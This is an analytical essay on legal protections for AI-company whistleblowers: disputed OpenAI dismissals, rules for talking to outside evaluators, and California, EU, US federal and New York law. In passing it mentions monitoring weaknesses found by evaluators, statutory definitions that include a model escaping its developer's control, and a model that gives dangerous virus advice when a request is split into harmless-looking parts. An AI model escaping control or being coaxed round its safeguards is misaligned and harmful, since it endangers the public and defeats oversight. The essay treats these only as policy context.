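The timing fits both explanations. The dismissals followed the investigation of the break-in, but they also came a month after the leak about Astra, about as long as a leak inquiry might take. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, points to other dates. On September 12, Altman called "employee-like access" for evaluators a great idea. Then, two days before OpenAI fired the three, its president signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an outside evaluator or auditor.

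Koch and his co-authors say OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. But a company can agree to share information without letting each employee choose what to share, and a company about to admit more outsiders has more reason to enforce its rules. The criticism is stronger if those rules were unclear, and the letter describes OpenAI as developing its policies for the investigation "in real time". Employees could hardly have broken a clear policy if the company was still writing it. OpenAI may be referring to older, more general confidentiality rules, but it hasn't said so.

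Some evidence on comparable treatment favours the company. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July petition on slowing AI development. One of them, the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, has also publicly expressed worry about monitorability, and he was still in his job in October. Holding these views was evidently not enough to get someone fired. But Pachocki would be far harder to replace than the three researchers, and OpenAI might tolerate an opinion while punishing close contact with outsiders. Nobody has reported how many other employees used Signal for work, or whose phones the security staff asked to see.

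Wang's treatment looks the most disproportionate. By her account, she opened one email by accident and reported it within minutes. That is far less serious than giving away a model design, yet she lost her job along with the other two. Either her account leaves something out, as OpenAI's reference to repeated violations suggests, or the email was not the real reason she lost her job.

OpenAI does worst on documented process. Korbak says the head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, but did not specify what Korbak had said to METR and put nothing in writing. The letter also mentions a rumour about a shared board-level memo, an allegation OpenAI never raised with the three. If the rumour played any part in the decision, they had no chance to correct a mistake. A company should tell a suspected leaker which rule they are accused of breaking, even if it withholds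 some evidence to protect the people who supplied it.

OpenAI has not identified an outside investigator, and its own security staff examined the phones. The Safety and Security Committee could commission a review by someone who doesn't report to management, and the letter is a good reason to do so.

As of October 23, OpenAI had not publicly described the conduct or the information involved. Former employees' privacy is sometimes a reason for a company to say little, but it is a weak one here because Balesni has invited OpenAI to write to the three directly with any specific concerns. He expects it won't, because he thinks the stated reasons are a pretext.

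The public evidence therefore doesn't establish whether the three broke a serious rule, or whether OpenAI would have fired other people for the same thing. If Korbak did send METR something he shouldn't have, but a less troublesome employee would have got only a warning, then OpenAI both disciplined him for a real offence and retaliated against him.

The dismissals may frighten other employees, whatever the reason for them. An employee who talks to evaluators every week knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over information, but not which information. According to NPR, an unnamed research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. One was to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

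### Where cooperation with an evaluator ends

An employee's permission to talk to an evaluator covers only certain people, subjects and ways of communicating, and an employee can respect one of these limits while breaking another. Suppose the company with the monitoring gap hires outside evaluators to examine it. The evaluators sign a confidentiality agreement, and the company agrees to show them last month's logs and makes the engineer their contact.

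| What she does | Is it authorised? |
|---|---|
| Sends last month's logs | Yes |
| Mentions, without being asked, that the monitoring also failed in the spring | Unclear: it bears on their question but falls outside the agreed period |
| Sends the logs through a personal messaging app | The information is authorised but the method is not |
| Describes the next model, which will be harder to monitor | No, although she may believe the danger justifies it |
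| Gives the logs to a friend at the same organisation who isn't on the project | No |

The failure in the spring is the hard case. If the employee doesn't mention it, the evaluators may write an accurate report about one bad month and miss a recurring fault. The real investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had a similar limit, since OpenAI's terms excluded the earlier incidents in training. Outsiders depend on insiders to tell them when important evidence lies outside the material they were given. An employee who fears for her job will answer only the questions the evaluators think to ask, and the public will still read the result as an independent assessment.

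OpenAI has reason to want contacts who speak frankly. In a three-week pilot that ended on August 11, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring. OpenAI told METR that it had patched the weaknesses affecting the live system, but METR has not checked this.

Before an evaluation begins, the company and the evaluators should agree in writing on who may talk, about what, and on which apps. The company's contact should be free to tell the evaluators anything relevant to the question they are studying, since they have promised to keep it confidential. The contact could then discuss the failure in the spring but not the design of the next model, unless the question was about future monitoring. For doubtful cases, the contact needs a named person who must answer within a day, because a committee would take too long for an evaluation that lasts a week.

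A first use of the wrong app should normally lead to a warning. Passing a model design to someone with no right to see it could justify dismissal, but the company should first have to show the employee and a board committee the allegation and the evidence, and tell the evaluators that it is replacing their contact. If executives worry that this gives a real spy time to do more damage, they could suspend the employee's access within minutes and still wait a week before deciding whether to fire them.

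## What the law protects

Written terms for talking to evaluators would help an employee only as long as her employer respected them. If the employer fired her anyway, she would need a law that a court could enforce, and the law protects only some warnings.

A *protected disclosure* is a report that an employer may not legally punish someone for making. A worker's protection depends on whether the law covers people in her job, whether it covers the problem she is reporting, whether she told someone the law allows her to tell, and what a court can give her if her employer retaliates anyway. A problem with any one of these can defeat her case. For example, if the law protects only reports to managers and officials, an engineer who tells a journalist about a crime may lose even though the crime was real.

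### Dangers that break no law

AI staff have most trouble with the second question, because much whistleblower law protects only reports of illegality. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a typical statute, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. It protects public and private employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law, either to a government agency or inside their company. The employee doesn't have to be right, but she needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information discloses a violation, according to the summary of the rule in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

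Few laws specify how safe an AI model has to be, so an engineer may have good evidence that a model could help someone make a weapon and still be unable to name a law her company has violated. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the break-in at Hugging Face and warned a government body. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected that person.

Some laws protect workers in other fields who report a danger, even if it doesn't break a law. Bullock and Arnold cite a federal statute that lets government employees report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and another that protects railway workers who report a hazardous condition in good faith. Among state laws, Sayidali and colleagues name only New York's as an exception to the usual focus on illegality, but Bullock and Arnold quote a similar one in Illinois.

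### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected some warnings about danger since January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

The Act's main protections cover a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The engineer who maintained the monitoring software would probably qualify, while a colleague who designs the company's website would not. Someone who trains models is harder to classify because the Act doesn't specify how much responsibility for risk is enough. Legislators removed contractors from these protections before passing the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis.

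A covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a *catastrophic risk*. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
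- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

The assistant for children's medicines would almost certainly fall outside this definition even if it poisoned a thousand children, because each overdose would be a separate incident and the assistant would have done none of the three things.

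SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a violation of the Act itself, as well as one who reports a safety concern above this catastrophic threshold. Sayidali and colleagues leave out the first ground when they write that the law protects safety disclosures only above the threshold. The Act requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the developer breaks its framework or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. Breaking a published safety promise can therefore be illegal at the largest companies, and employees who are not "covered" can report it too, because SB 53 preserves their rights under section 1102.5.

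Covered employees may report a problem to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct it. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators.

The large developers must also provide an internal process for anonymous reports. They must send the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken, whereas OpenAI's published policy sets no deadline for safety concerns. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, still welcomed the secure channel and the requirement to tell staff their rights. The Act never expressly orders a company to investigate, though it would be hard to send the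 monthly updates without doing so.

An employee who sues must first show that her report probably contributed to her punishment. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have punished her for legitimate reasons even if she had said nothing. Outsiders struggled to judge this in the disputed dismissals at Google and OpenAI, but the company has the records. Courts don't attach a number to "clear and convincing", but suppose a judge requires 75% confidence. The employee would then win even if the judge thought it 65% likely that the company would have fired her anyway, whereas she would lose under the ordinary civil standard of more than 50%.

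A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from using their rights. If the employee wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees. From 2027, the Attorney General will publish an annual report with anonymised information about the disclosures received, which should give outsiders their first official indication of how much staff use the law.

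### The European Union

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act, with effect from August 2, 2026. The Directive covers far more people than SB 53. It protects employees in any job, contractors, former staff, job applicants, trainees and shareholders, as well as colleagues who help someone make a report. People who report need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach of the law, including one that has not happened yet but very probably will.

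Someone in Europe may report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. Whoever receives the report must normally acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months. The person reporting can also go public if nobody takes appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. If their employer then harms them, the employer must prove that it had a justified reason other than the report.

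The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange messages with the office's staff. For the tool's first eight months, people could use it to report a breach of the AI Act, but Article 87 did not yet protect them for doing so.

The Directive still requires a breach of the law, but the AI Act gives staff more to report. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public health and safety. Evidence that a model is dangerous may therefore also be evidence that its developer has broken the law, even if the developer followed its own framework. The duty applies to models on the European market, so it may not help staff worried about a model their company uses only internally.

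### Federal law in the United States

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private-sector employees. Congress has protected reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, often after a scandal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act followed the 2008 financial crisis. These two laws could help an AI researcher who believed her company had lied to investors about a model's safety, but would not help one who believed only that the model was dangerous.

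| | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Dodd-Frank Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Staff of listed companies and of their contractors | People who report to the SEC | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | Suspected fraud or breaches of SEC rules | Suspected breaches of securities law | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, and failures to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" |
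| To whom | A federal agency, Congress or a supervisor | The SEC | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor or a colleague who can act |
| Main remedies | Reinstatement and back pay | Reinstatement and double back pay | Reinstatement, double back pay and compensation |

In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect Paul Somers, because it defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC. Somers, a vice president at a company that owns data centres, had told senior managers about suspected breaches of securities law. The company dismissed him before he had told the SEC.

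An employee who follows her company's advice to raise a concern internally first may therefore lose her claim to double back pay. Sarbanes-Oxley protects internal reports, but it mainly covers staff of listed companies, who have only 180 days to complain. Someone at a privately owned AI developer who speaks only to her manager may have no protection under either law.

Financial rewards also encourage people to report concerns outside the company. In *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), written for employers, the law firm Debevoise explains that the SEC can pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of what it collects in a successful case with penalties above $1 million. The Justice Department has its own programme, which only rewards information the government doesn't already have. Debevoise warns that this gives staff a reason to contact the department before telling their employer, who might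 have fixed the problem sooner.

#### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would largely close the gap for AI staff. The bill defines an "AI violation" to include any failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, such as the memo Leopold Aschenbrenner says he wrote at OpenAI. Companies could not use a contract to remove these rights or force a dispute into arbitration. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements may be deterring people from speaking up.

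The bill's wording may not protect an engineer who is the first to notice a danger and warns her manager before the company has had any chance to respond. An opposing lawyer could argue that she wasn't reporting a *failure* to respond. Congress could avoid this argument by protecting reports of the danger itself.

Grassley introduced the bill on May 15, 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health and labour committee. LegisLetter, a bill tracker, listed no further action on *S. 1792* as of June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment added contractors, but Grassley's original bill already covered independent contractors.

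The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on December 8. Its announcement does not mention AI whistleblowers. The negotiators worked from a version the committee had approved in June and another the House had passed in July. If neither version contained the whistleblower protections, the negotiators would have had to add them. Congress had enacted neither the amendment nor the separate bill by December 8. If it enacts neither before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

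Other proposals could strengthen or weaken these protections. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) describes an October bill to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies the Federal Trade Commission regulates. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a broadly worded version of the draft could remove California's new protections.

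### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and the final version on March 27, 2026. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks, follow them, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The law's definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), one difference is that a model's escape from control counts only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

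Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act protected whistleblowers, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The law firm Davis Polk also lists the lack of whistleblower protections as a notable difference from California's law. Employees can't sue under the RAISE Act, which leaves enforcement to the state.

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law partly makes up for the omission, because it already protects private employees who reasonably believe that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also covers former employees and independent contractors. Debevoise warns companies that people they dismiss for raising concerns about AI safeguards could sue under section 740. New York's general employment law therefore protects some warnings that California's specialised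 AI law does not.

### One engineer in three places

Suppose an engineer's job is to make a new model cheaper to run. While reading transcripts, she notices that the model gives surprisingly good advice on growing a dangerous virus if the user splits the request into harmless-looking questions. The model has passed every test in the company's framework. She tells her director that the launch should wait, and two weeks later the company fires her.

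In San Francisco, she would probably have no claim under SB 53's main protections, because assessing risk is not part of her job. Section 1102.5 covers her, but she reported a danger, not a violation of the law, so her lawyer would look for a violation. If the company had publicly stated that the model couldn't help with dangerous viruses, she might have had reasonable cause to think the statement was false and therefore illegal, provided she believed so when she spoke. A member of the safety team who gave the director the same warning in the same meeting would have a much better case.

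In Berlin, the company would need a good reason to dismiss her even if her warning did not count as whistleblowing. German law requires this for any employee who has worked for more than six months at a business with more than ten staff. Her warning may well count, though, because passing the company's own tests doesn't prove that the company adequately mitigated a systemic risk. If the tests had never tried splitting up a request, she would have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act. Her lawyer would still have to check whether the German whistleblower statute covers such a breach, because EU directives take effect mainly through national laws and the German statute lists the rules it covers.

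She would be worst off in Texas. The state's whistleblower statute covers only public employees, and private employers can generally dismiss people for any reason or none. The Texas Supreme Court made an exception in 1985 for employees fired solely for refusing to commit a crime, but her employer didn't ask her to commit one. Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank wouldn't help either, since she did not accuse the company of misleading investors. California's employment laws generally protect people who work in California, so they probably wouldn't cover her even if the company had its headquarters there.

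In both American cases, the law would have protected her better if she had accused the company of an offence, but she only wanted more testing.

### Whether staff should need a broken rule

Legislators could close this gap by protecting reports that a company has broken its own policies. A draft of California's expert report on frontier AI seemed to suggest this, according to Bullock and Arnold. The idea has some appeal because a judge can more easily compare what a company did with what it promised than decide whether a model is dangerous, and the company has little reason to object to a standard it wrote itself.

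Bullock and Arnold strongly advised against protecting staff only when they report a breach of company policy, because this would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. SB 53 has a milder form of this problem. The largest developers must publish a framework but choose most of its contents, so staff have less to report if it contains few firm promises.

Bullock and Arnold preferred to protect anyone who reasonably believes there is a substantial and specific danger to the public. This standard would not protect someone with only a general fear that AI will end badly, or OpenAI's testers, whose unease about GPT-4o was not specific. But it would protect the engineer with the transcripts. Sayidali and colleagues add that courts have not required a catastrophe before a federal employee may speak up about such a danger.

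Companies reasonably worry that such reports would reveal trade secrets, but that concern is mainly about who should receive them. Bullock and Arnold propose a secure government hotline or office, which would keep secrets from competitors and give officials a procedure for acting on what they learn. California provides some of this protection. It exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, and the Attorney General must strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing a report to another agency.

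The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also gives people immunity when they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. But they must do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so the immunity does not cover reports of dangers that appear to be legal. A government office could still leak the secret or be hacked. That risk justifies spending on the office's security, but it is a weak reason to let a company punish the only person who noticed a danger.

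Mistaken reports are the other common worry. Debevoise points out that whistleblowers may have valid concerns but lack the wider context, such as the costs of the alternatives. An engineer who has read a few alarming transcripts may not know that another team has already built a filter for such outputs. A reasonable-belief standard would still protect her if she reported them, and officials would spend time on a problem the company had already solved.

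The burden of mistaken reports seems manageable. If a new office received 200 a year and spent two working days on each, the work would occupy about two officials full-time. A confidential report doesn't stop a launch by itself, and the company can explain the filter. Denying protection to honest mistakes would also silence people who were right, because an engineer usually can't tell whether she is right until someone with more information investigates.

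The better rule is to protect people who report a danger they reasonably believe is serious, and to keep a breach of the company's published framework as an additional ground for protection. It should cover everyone who works on the system, including contractors, when they report inside the company or to a secure government office. Nobody can take back a disclosure to the press if the engineer turns out to be wrong, so it is sensible to apply the European conditions there, which would require her to give the authorities a chance to act first unless the danger was too urgent to wait.
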